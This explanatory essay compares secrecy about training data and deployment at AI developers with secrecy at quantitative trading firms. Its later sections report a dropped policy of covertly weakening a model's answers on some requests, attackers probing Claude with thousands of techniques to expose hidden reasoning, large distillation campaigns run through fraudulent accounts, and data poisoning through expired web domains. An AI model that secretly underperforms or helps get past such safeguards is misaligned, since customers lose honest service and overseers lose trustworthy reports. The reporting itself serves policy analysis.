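# Secrecy about training data and model deployment in AI companies, compared with quantitative trading firms, and what it does to outside scrutiny

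## What trading firms and AI developers keep secret, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Quantitative trading firms use statistical models and automated execution to trade shares, bonds and other assets with their own money or their investors'. Both industries use very large amounts of data to make predictions, AI developers about text and trading firms about prices, and both tell outsiders little about how they do it. Trading firms have kept their methods secret for decades, though financial regulators have sometimes forced them to allow inspection. AI developers have a shorter history of secrecy and far more customers, and people disagree about whether they should keep their methods secret, publish them, or show them to inspectors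 in confidence.

The disagreement is about data curation and deployment. Data curation means choosing, filtering, deduplicating, weighting, buying and generating the data a model learns from. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for customers or only inside the company.

### From web pages to a trained model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its weights, billions of internal numbers, are adjusted so that it predicts each next token better. It is then trained on smaller, more selective material, and finally practises tasks. Developers publish outlines of this process. OpenAI (2025) listed collection, a first filtering, deduplication and post-training, followed by deployment. The best guide to the details is Olmo 3, a model family built at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its makers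 published everything, including the data, code and intermediate versions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Olmo 3 shows what kinds of choices a developer faces, but it is far smaller than a frontier model, so we can only guess how commercial developers make those choices.

Developers first collect data from the public web, mostly through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and through their own crawlers. The European Union's AI Act obliges them to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, the company's crawler GPTBot and a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026, but gives only categories for the websites, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, evaluated 38 such summaries for *Enforcement day is here!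 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found no developer that listed the specific sites it crawls. Most developers that used Common Crawl also left out which version, so nobody can look up the pages.

Deduplication can remove most of the documents in a web crawl. Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web documents. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and then deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated passages, such as menus and footers, from the remaining pages. *CuraWeb* (2026), a separate project on twelve years of Common Crawl, went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by deleting only exact copies.

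Developers then filter the remaining text. The Olmo team used one classifier to assign topics and another to score quality, sorting web text into 480 bins (24 topics by 20 quality grades). The quality score measures how closely a text resembles a chosen set of examples, which included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum. Commercial developers confirm that they filter and deduplicate their data, but they do not publish their thresholds or examples, even though a different set of examples would produce a different model.

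The next step is to choose the mixture, meaning how much of each bin goes into training. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, and measured how well each one predicted text from a range of test tasks. They fitted an equation linking blend to score and solved it for the best blend. This blend gave science, mathematics and software much more weight than they have on the web. In a trial with larger models, it improved the average result, though 13 of 54 tasks got worse. The team also repeated the best pages. In one example, it discarded the bottom 40% of a topic and used the top 5% seven times.

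Official disclosures reveal little about this step. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require developers to reveal the exact mix. They tick one of three size ranges, and for text both OpenAI and Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models calls the data "a proprietary mix" and describes the cleaning in one sentence.

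Four further kinds of material come from outside the open web or from other models.

- Licensed data. Asked whether it had bought licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" and described broad partnerships. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company answered yes and named nobody. The European Commission accepts this brevity because the rights holders are themselves parties to the contracts.
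- Human labelling. People write model answers, or choose the better of two. OpenAI reports hiring experienced professionals to produce examples of office work. Much of this labour passes through intermediaries that serve several competitors, so one leak can expose many companies. After a breach at the supplier Mercor, Meta suspended its work there and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).
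- Synthetic data, which other models generate. It made up about 58 of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage. OpenAI named three of its released models as generators and added unnamed internal and third-party ones. Anthropic gave only the types of model it used, and stated that some were its own and not on the market.
- Practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. A task might be to fix a bug in a copy of a real code base, with an automatic grader running the tests.

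Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, reported that practice tasks for training AI models typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Some developers have moved the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A rival that knows which tasks a developer is buying can tell which skills the developer intends to sell next, even without seeing the model.

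### From market data to a trade

Citadel's *Inside EQR* describes how the firm's equity research group works. Researchers use incoming data to produce predictions, the system builds portfolios from them, and trades go out to the market. Trading firms start with market data (prices, volumes, orders) and what the industry calls alternative data, which is anything else that might affect a price, such as card spending or satellite images of car parks. Renaissance Technologies, one of the oldest quantitative trading firms, adds more than 40 terabytes a day to its research database.

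Staff first clean the data by correcting errors and making sure that each figure carries the date on which a trader could have known it. A model that uses later information will do well in a simulation and then lose money in real trading. Researchers then search the cleaned data for trading signals, measurable patterns that predict price movements well enough to trade on. Citadel gives the example of momentum, the tendency of a rising share to keep rising. A researcher asks why that should happen. News may spread slowly, or large investors may split their purchases over several days, and each explanation implies a different test. If a signal passes, researchers simulate trading on it with trading costs included, and finally test it on data they had set aside. Even then the advantage is small, "just a little bit of predictive skill above chance" in the words of one Citadel research lead, and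 it is profitable only across many thousands of unrelated predictions.

Portfolio software then weighs the forecasts against risk and cost, and execution code places the orders, usually in pieces, to keep the firm's own buying from pushing the price up. Citadel can discuss momentum freely because textbooks already cover it, but it does not publish the specific signals it trades, its cleaned data, its estimates of trading cost or its code. Similarly, an AI developer may say that it filters web data but withhold the filter.

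Who may question a trading firm also depends on whose money is at risk. A proprietary trading firm such as Optiver trades its own capital and has no clients to report to. Renaissance and Citadel manage funds, and outside investors in a fund expect to hear about returns, fees and risk, but seldom about code. Both kinds of firm answer to exchanges and regulators. Neither sells access to its models, whereas AI developers have customers who use their secret models every day.

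### What there is to hide about deployment

An AI company decides which model answers a customer's request, with what hidden instructions and filters, and the customer cannot see these choices. In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) drew attention to a policy in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5. Under the policy, Anthropic would make the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models, for instance by altering the prompt, without telling the customer. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the policy after researchers protested. They knew about the policy only because Anthropic had documented it, and few users could have discovered it by experiment at that frequency.

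Models also change after launch. OpenAI notes in the documentation for GPT-5.6 that it is "continually iterating" on its models, so a launched model's scores may differ from those OpenAI published earlier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, which is a serious difficulty for outside assessors.

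AI developers restrict access to some models. In September 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Fable 5.1 is for everyone, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Developers also reserve some models for their own staff, a practice called internal deployment. Public documents contain little about it, but Anthropic states that it may train on data from its employees' use of "internal-only model versions", so unreleased models may influence the ones it sells.

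### What the law counts as a secret

Trade secret law may cover most of this. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Definitions* (2021) covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including compilations, methods and code, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, confirms that a combination of information can qualify if it meets the same definition. This matters to both industries because much of their raw material is publicly available.

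Until 2016, the legal test for a trade secret referred to what "the public" knew. Congress changed "the public" to people who could profit from the information, so a filtering rule that every rival already uses is not a secret, even if few customers have heard of it. The law gives a remedy against theft, bribery, spying and breach of confidence, but not against a competitor who reaches the same method independently or takes a product apart to see how it works.

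To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. In return, the inventor may stop everyone else from using the invention, including people who discover it independently, generally for twenty years from filing. A trade secret has no fixed term and lasts as long as it stays secret. Patenting looks unattractive for a recipe for mixing training data or a trading signal, because the owner would have to publish it and could hardly tell whether rivals were using it in private.

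Courts decide how general a statement can be and still count as a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, observes that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific instructions than for broad descriptions.

### Who wants to see in

Rivals want the recipe. Other outsiders mostly want something narrower, and their needs differ a good deal.

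Rights holders, such as authors and publishers, need to know whether a developer used their work. The EU summary does not include this, because the European Commission calls for it to list the largest web domains, not individual works. For anything smaller, the Commission only recommends that developers answer enquiries. Individuals similarly want to know whether their personal data was used. Customers need to know which model they are paying for and when it changes, and a business building on a model needs some idea of which languages and groups the model's training data covers.

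Researchers need more information, and sometimes they need the data itself. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that this contamination can make a spurious reward look as effective as a real one. Outsiders also can't judge whether someone has planted harmful material in data they can't see.

Investors in a fund need to know what risks produced its returns. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI companies' investors and insurers need evidence that the promised safeguards exist. Courts need evidence relevant to the dispute before them and can order a party to produce it under seal. Market regulators need to reconstruct who traded what, and why. The EU's AI Office can check a developer's summary of its training data and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,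 but it does not check the data work by work. The general public has the least specific claim. Hattingh compares public disclosure to an ingredient label, which can be useful years later when somebody discovers that an ingredient is toxic. He concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might meet part of the public's interest.

A company can disclose information publicly, allow confidential inspection, or do neither. Public disclosure makes the information available to everyone, including rivals. Confidential inspection gives a regulator, auditor or evaluator access on condition that they do not pass on what they see, though they may publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. A company can choose differently for different information, or use both approaches for the same information, as IBM has for its training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*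 (2025), which reported transparency scores for thirteen companies, only IBM described the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and also gave access to parties such as auditors.

Inspections also vary in depth. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define black-box access as the ability to send a model inputs and observe its outputs, without seeing its internals. White-box access adds the internals, including the model's weights and its activity as it computes, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is intermediate and exposes a few internal measurements. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers usually have black-box access, while the developer's own staff have white-box access. Outsiders have less than black-box access to a trading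 firm's model. They may see the firm's orders in the market, often without a name attached, but they cannot query the model.

Definitions of white-box access vary somewhat. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and the process used to prepare it. Charnock and colleagues use the more common definition, which separates information about a model from access to the model. Under that definition, an evaluator with full white-box access can examine every weight and still have no list of the data the model was trained on.

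## Why trading firms keep their methods secret

A trading signal loses value as more people trade on it. Suppose a pattern in the data predicts that a share will rise by the end of the day. A firm that buys on the pattern pushes the price part of the way up, which leaves less of the rise for anyone who buys afterwards. If a second firm finds the same pattern, the two split the gain, and if many firms find it, the price jumps as soon as the pattern appears and nobody earns much.

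Trading costs magnify the loss. Suppose a signal earns 8 hundredths of a percent per trade before costs, and fees and the gap between buying and selling prices take 3, leaving the firm 5. If a second trader halves the gross gain to 4, the firm keeps only 1, so its profit falls by 80%. With costs of 1, profit would fall from 7 to 3, or by 57%. More generally, if the gross gain is g, costs are c and a rival takes a fraction f of the gross gain, profit falls by a fraction f × g / (g − c), so signals with thin margins lose the largest share of their profit.

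People who have worked in the industry describe profits shrinking as competitors find the same signals. A scientist at Renaissance Technologies once noticed that options and futures on the same share index stopped trading 15 minutes apart, and the firm made money from the gap for a time, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*. Such easy finds disappeared as competitors multiplied. Peter Brown, who later co-led the firm, told a conference in 2013 that strong and sensible signals "would have long ago been traded out", so Renaissance looks for large numbers of weak ones. Jane Street, a proprietary trading firm, alleged that its profit from one strategy fell by more than half almost as soon as a trader who knew it left, according to *Izzy Englander's hedge fund sued by rival*. These accounts come from interested parties, but finance researchers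 have also found that a signal's returns shrink after a journal publishes it.

A firm's own trading can also use up its signals. Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded Renaissance, concluded early on that too much money would hurt the returns of Medallion, the firm's best-known fund. Renaissance therefore caps the fund's size and pays out the profits every six months.

### Positions, data and code

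Firms also want to hide what they hold. If other traders know a fund will be buying a share all week, they can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. If they know the fund has borrowed heavily and must sell after a certain loss, they can sell ahead of it.

The market turmoil of August 2007 illustrates the danger of leaks, although none had occurred. Medallion lost about 20% in a week, or more than $1 billion, according to Zuckerman (2019), in *Bitter Lawsuits. Epic Meltdowns. Vicious Arguments. Jim Simons' Renaissance Made Him Billions*. Simons feared that the fund's banks would demand more collateral than it could supply, and ordered his staff to sell shares. The first sales pushed prices down and caused further losses. A rival who had known about the sales in advance could have profited at Medallion's expense.

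However, the firms' strategies had become similar despite the secrecy. Renaissance's rivals shared about a quarter of its positions. Teitelbaum (2007), in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, found that Renaissance and its competitor AQR had four of their ten largest shareholdings in common that June. Researchers working separately on similar data had reached similar conclusions, and because they worked in secret, none could see how many others would be selling at the same time.

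The case for protecting data and code is simpler, because both are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Renaissance spent heavily on collecting and cleaning data. Nick Patterson, a former researcher there, told Bloomberg that having to get data into shape before testing an idea slows the work "tremendously". A rival who obtained the cleaned database would save most of that time. Goldman Sachs paid about $500 million in 1999 for the company whose trading system it went on to develop, according to the New York Court of Appeals decision in *The People v. Sergey Aleynikov*. One Goldman employee testified that a start-up programmer with a copy of such code would have "the answer in the back of the book".

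### How firms protect their methods

Some firms divide their work into compartments, so that employees see only what they need for their own jobs. Courts will enforce these boundaries. In *KCG Holdings, Inc. et al v. Khandekar* (2020), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York ruled against an employee of the financial services firm KCG who had looked at trade secrets without authorization while he worked there. The judge barred him from using them and ordered him to pay the firm's legal and investigation costs.

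Dividing research into compartments makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's work, and Renaissance chose to share work within the firm instead. "We make sure everyone knows what everyone else is doing," Simons said in 2010. One departing researcher could therefore take away a great deal of knowledge, so the firm gives its staff strong reasons to stay, and few leave. It defers a quarter of their pay and invests it in its Medallion fund for four years, and it lets them buy shares in the fund according to their contribution.

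Many firms use non-compete clauses, which forbid departing employees to work for a competitor for a fixed period, often while the old employer keeps paying them (garden leave). The delay is useful because trading signals lose value over time, so a trader who starts a new job after a year knows less that is still worth money. Jump Trading sued in London to keep a former trader, Damien Couture, out of a rival firm for up to another year. His lawyers replied that nobody could remember millions of lines of code, according to Bloomberg's *Jump Trading Star Quant Can't Hold Secret Code in His Head* (2023). They are surely right about the code, but a trader may easily remember which ideas worked and which failed, and that could save a competitor years of research. Jane Street does not use non-compete clauses, according to *Jane Street accuses Millennium Management and two ex-employees of stealing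 trade secrets*.

Firms also limit what they tell investors. Philippe Bonnefoy, who once had money in Medallion, recalled phoning a Manhattan number to hear a recording of the monthly returns. When Renaissance gave outside investors an example of a signal, it chose one that was harmless to reveal because it was too weak to make much money. The French market was slightly more likely to rise when it was sunny in Paris. Simons answered "Not much" when Teitelbaum asked him in 2007 what he could say about Medallion's strategy.

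A more drastic step is to have no outside investors. Renaissance stopped taking new money from outsiders into Medallion in 1993. It raised the fund's fees, eventually to 5% of assets and 44% of profits, and returned nearly all the remaining outside capital in 2005. Since then Medallion has belonged to employees and a few people with close ties to the firm. Closing the fund removed a group of people who were entitled to ask questions, but secrecy may not have been the main motive. When a fund can invest only a limited amount profitably, its owners earn more if all the money in it is theirs. Renaissance continued to sell other funds to outside investors, and those have done less well than Medallion.

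When these measures fail, firms sue. The Texas Lawbook reports that Quantlab, a high-frequency trading firm in Houston, won $12.2 million from two men over its algorithms, and that an appeal court upheld the award after a legal battle of about a decade.

### Renaissance against two former employees

Pavel Volfbeyn and Alexander Belopolsky, physicists with MIT doctorates, joined Renaissance in 2001 and moved to Millennium, Israel Englander's hedge fund firm, in 2003. Zuckerman writes that they quit, but Teitelbaum reported that Renaissance fired them for refusing to sign non-compete contracts. Both physicists had signed agreements not to use or share Renaissance's secrets.

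Simons went to Englander's office and demanded that he dismiss the two researchers. Englander asked for proof, but Simons would not tell him much. To show that someone has stolen a secret, you have to describe it. In December 2003, Renaissance sued the researchers and Millennium in a New York state court, and the researchers countersued. Meanwhile, they built a trading system for Englander and made about $100 million in profits. They said they had relied on open-source software and academic papers.

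The evidence against the men grew as the case went on. According to Zuckerman, an independent expert concluded that they had used much of the same source code as Medallion and a similar model of how their own trades moved prices. One of their strategies was called "Henry's signal", and Renaissance had a similar strategy with the same name, after Simons's partner Henry Laufer. At least one expert witness found the men's explanations so doubtful that he refused to testify for them.

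In their defence, they alleged that Renaissance had broken securities laws and had expected them to help. Burton and Teitelbaum (2007), in *Ex-Simons Employees Say Firm Pursued Illegal Trades*, described three strategies from a heavily redacted court order. Volfbeyn said his superiors told him to write an algorithm to uncover confidential information in POSIT, an electronic system that matched buyers and sellers anonymously. By his account, he refused, another employee took over the project, and Renaissance used the strategy until POSIT's operator took countermeasures. The second strategy involved limit orders, which are instructions to trade only at a set price or better. The third used swaps, which are contracts to exchange streams of payments, and the men called it "a massive scam" that violated the rules on short selling.

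Renaissance denied all the allegations, called them a smokescreen, and asked the court to stop the men from using them in their defence. Judge Ira Gammerman refused in July 2007, writing that the firm had provided no evidence to dispute the claims. His procedural ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

No court ever decided that, or whether the men had stolen anything. Millennium had already settled in June. It paid Renaissance $20 million and fired both researchers, according to Cravath's *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), a notice from the law firm that represented Renaissance. The two men reached a separate, confidential settlement in 2008. Some of Simons's staff were angry because $20 million was a fraction of what the pair had earned for Englander. Renaissance got the two men out of the market for a time and warned other employees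 against following them, but the lawsuit also led newspapers to describe three strategies that the firm would have preferred to keep private.

### The prosecutions of Sergey Aleynikov

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, which makes trading decisions in fractions of a second. The federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2d Cir. 2012) gives the background. He earned $400,000 a year, more than any other programmer in his group. In April 2009 he accepted a job paying over $1 million a year at Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up that had no trading system yet. Teza's founder expected to have one within six months, although building one usually takes a team years.

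Goldman gave Aleynikov access to all the source code but did not allow him to take it away. Programmers could not email code to themselves, and from home they could only view their office computers remotely. The bank's security systems blocked most websites to which staff might upload code, but did not block one in Germany. On 5 June 2009, his last day, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of code and uploaded them to the German site. He then deleted the record of his commands, but Goldman had a backup. The bank found the transfers later that month and called the FBI, whose agents arrested him in July as he returned from a visit to Teza. He told them that he had meant to collect open-source software. Some of the files did contain it, but many more contained Goldman's own code.

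A federal jury convicted him in December 2010 on two counts, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. This was about four times the probation department's recommendation, according to Courthouse News' *Programmer Gets 8 Years for Stealing Trade Code*.

In February 2012 the Second Circuit reversed both convictions. One was under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen "goods" across state lines. The judges held that code sent over a network is intangible and therefore not goods. The outcome could thus depend on the physical form of the theft. The same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a Société Générale trader who had printed thousands of pages of similar code, as Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* explains.

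The other conviction was under the Economic Espionage Act, and the ruling on it affected the whole industry. The Act protected a trade secret only if it related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman had never intended to sell or license its system, because the profits "depended on no one else having it". The court therefore concluded that the system was not such a product, so the Act did not cover the theft of its code.

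Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the result but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt what Aleynikov did, and hoped that it would return to the question. Within the year, Congress passed the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012* (2012), which extended the offence to secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. Congress meant to overcome the Aleynikov decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014). The law now covers a program that a firm uses only for its own trading.

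The new wording came too late to apply to Aleynikov, but New York prosecutors had charged him again in September 2012 under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. At the 2015 trial, Navin Kumar, who had spent up to two years designing one of the copied programs for Goldman, compared it with software that Aleynikov had placed in Teza's online account. He recognised about a dozen of his own design decisions. Teza's owner testified that he had not hired Aleynikov in the hope of getting Goldman's code.

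The jury deliberated for eight days, convicted Aleynikov on one count, acquitted him on another and could not agree on a third. The trial judge, Daniel Conviser, then set the conviction aside, ruling that code on a hard drive is not tangible and that the prosecution had not proved an intent to appropriate it. An appeal court restored the conviction in 2017, and the New York Court of Appeals agreed in 2018, reasoning that a copy on a disk takes up physical space. Conviser wrote in the New York Supreme Court's *People v Aleynikov* (2018) that he still disagreed with both courts. In October 2018 he sentenced Aleynikov to time served, the year he had already spent in federal prison. The New York Appellate Division, First Department, upheld the conviction and sentence in *People v Aleynikov* (2019), more than ten years after the upload.

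### Luck, error and misconduct

Secrecy protects bad methods as well as good ones. An outsider who can't examine a trading model can't tell whether its profits come from skill, chance, risks that have not yet caused losses, or breaking the rules. Trading firms can reply that nobody needs to see the model, because investors can withdraw their money if the returns disappoint them, and regulators can check whether a fund values its holdings honestly and treats its customers fairly.

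The US Department of Labor's *Grant of Individual Exemption Involving Renaissance Technologies* (2012) allowed the firm's employees to hold its Medallion fund in their retirement accounts. Among other conditions, it required that the accounts buy and sell at fair market value, that share prices come from independent sources, and that holders be able to withdraw at least every quarter. A regulator can enforce these conditions without learning any of the firm's trading signals. But these investors were insiders, who had an advantage that outside investors lack. Ivan Strasfeld, who had run the department's exemptions office, said in InvestmentNews' *DOL green lights exclusive hedge fund's retirement plan* that they "were very familiar with their own hedge fund".

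With enough results, investors can rule out luck fairly well. If 1,000 unskilled funds each had an even chance of beating the market in a given year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row, and their managers would look talented. Medallion's record is much stronger, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it. By November 2007 the fund had not had a losing quarter since early 1999, and it turned over its holdings dozens of times a year, so its results reflected a very large number of separate bets. A fund that holds shares for months provides evidence much more slowly, so its investors may wait many years before they can tell skill from luck.

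A trading firm's returns are a poor guide to hidden errors in its models. Medallion was up 50% for the year in July 2007, a few weeks before it lost a fifth of its value. Simons described the market's losses as more than twenty standard deviations from the average, which should almost never happen if a model describes the risk correctly. The most likely explanation is that the models took too little account of how many other firms held the same shares, a flaw that the earlier returns would not have revealed.

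Misconduct is even harder to detect from results, because the profits of an illegal strategy look like those of a legal one. If Volfbeyn's account of the POSIT algorithm was true, investors would have seen only a slightly better return. The public heard about his allegations because Renaissance took him to court and he used them in his defence. A manager can also invent returns, as Bernard Madoff did.

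Judging a fund by its results also does little for people who have not invested in it. Deutsche Bank and Barclays had lent to Medallion and would probably have faced billions of dollars in losses if the fund had kept falling in August 2007. Zuckerman writes that few people at the banks knew about the arrangements. A lender needs to understand a fund's risks before the losses begin, and a long run of good returns may make the lender less inclined to ask about them.

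## Why AI developers keep data and deployment secret

Unlike trading firms, AI developers at first published a good deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, included a table of the training data with each source's size and share of the mixture. Filtered pages from Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training, though OpenAI used fewer than half of their 410 billion tokens. WebText2, a smaller collection that OpenAI had gathered by following links, supplied 22% from only 19 billion tokens, each used about three times on average. A rival could copy those proportions but not the whole dataset, because OpenAI described two collections of books, totaling 67 billion tokens, only as "internet-based".

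Three years later OpenAI published far less. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the data as a mixture of public and licensed material. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how it built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It promised further details to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

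Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons, though he expected safety to become more important. He said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size.

Other companies did the same. In its *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024), Stability AI, a smaller developer, complained that reports on leading models often left out the data sources and the weight given to each, so nobody else could accurately reproduce the models. It published both for its own model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's European summaries of 2026 also leave out the proportions, and more is publicly known about GPT-3's data mixture than about GPT-6 Astra's. xAI has gone to court to argue that a disclosure law would expose its trade secrets.

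### The cost of finding a recipe

Nobody knows how to calculate the best data mixture in advance, so developers search for it with trial models, as the Olmo team did. Other researchers have published small versions of this search. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) reports on 472 language models, the largest with a billion parameters, trained on random blends of five kinds of text. In the *RegMix* (2024) trials, one model got 41% of its text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, while another got 29% from the code-sharing site GitHub. *RegMix* found that general web pages were more strongly linked to good results than Wikipedia was. Most people would call Wikipedia the better text, so a developer that relied on common sense might have chosen the wrong mixture.

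Suppose a developer tests 200 data mixtures at $50,000 each, spending $10 million to find the best one. A rival who learns that mixture can check it with a single $50,000 trial. If the developer can run ten trials a week, its search also takes 20 weeks, while the rival's check takes a week at most.

In practice the rival would probably need more than one trial, because it may not have the same sources and a mixture that suits one model may not suit a larger one. A good recipe is also worth more for the time it saves and the mistakes it prevents than for the money it saves. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion over nine months, or about $10 million every two hours, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering that training a frontier model can take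 weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, so a developer that starts with a poor mixture may waste a whole run.

A leaked training recipe does less damage than a leaked trading signal, because a language model works just as well after a rival copies its recipe. The developer loses only part of its lead, the time during which customers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

A recipe is worth most when it is new, so the case for keeping it secret weakens as the model ages. For example, a model might earn an extra $20 million a month during a lead that would have lasted nine months. The developer would lose $100 million if a leak let a rival catch up after four months, but $20 million if the rival caught up after eight. Developers can reply that they reuse much of a recipe from one model to the next, so a rival may still learn something about the current recipe from an old one.

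### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy a model without learning anything about its data. The rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models.

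In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the collection, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

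OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

The numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, contains counts for five companies over different periods.

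| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Distillation gives developers a reason to hide part of what a model produces. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning makes good training material because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic therefore withholds the full text from customers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports that new methods cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026)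 attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Honest customers and outside researchers cannot see the full reasoning either.

Anthropic is the only source for these counts, and it has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation as a reason to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It has described its evidence in general terms, as internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Fortune (2026) also asked where ordinary industry practice begins.

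Even if every count is right, distillation is a weak reason for withholding a description of the training data. A distiller needs accounts and good questions, and would gain little from a list of the websites the developer crawled. Distillation's success suggests that secrecy about data protects less than developers might hope, because anyone who can buy access to the model can extract much of what it learned.

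Secrecy about deployment can also conceal copying. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges as training data. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords to an American company this way. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of the same practice.

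### Theft and misuse

Model weights need more protection than a description of the data, because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer's safeguards. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against such theft. That is a long delay for a company competing with other developers, so Anthropic evidently took the danger seriously. Outsiders learned about the delay because a company that offers shares to the public must describe the risks to its business. Privately owned trading firms do not have to publish anything similar.

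Obtaining a company's data recipe would save a foreign government's developers time, though they would still need chips, engineers and the data itself. A company that publishes its recipe cannot restrict it to friendly readers. Anthropic argues that American chip controls are meant to preserve a lead over China and that copying erodes that lead. The same argument applies less strongly to publishing a recipe.

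Developers also fear that detailed disclosure would help people misuse their models. An attacker who knew how a safety filter worked could word requests to get past it. Anthropic described a company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. With a description of the defences, it could have skipped much of this testing. Attackers also compare models' safeguards. Zhipu's staff gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to two other models whose safeguards they considered weaker.

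A list of data sources can help attackers too. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed how someone could tamper with public image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and fill with new content. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in one collection. A developer takes a similar risk if it publishes the exact addresses it plans to crawl again. It takes much less risk if it publishes only the proportions of its data mixture, or the addresses it used for a model it has finished training.

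### Privacy and contracts

Web crawls include people's names, addresses and medical histories. A developer that published its whole dataset would spread this information further and republish many books and articles. These are strong reasons not to release the data, but much weaker reasons not to say where it came from, since a developer can name a website or a publisher without reproducing its contents.

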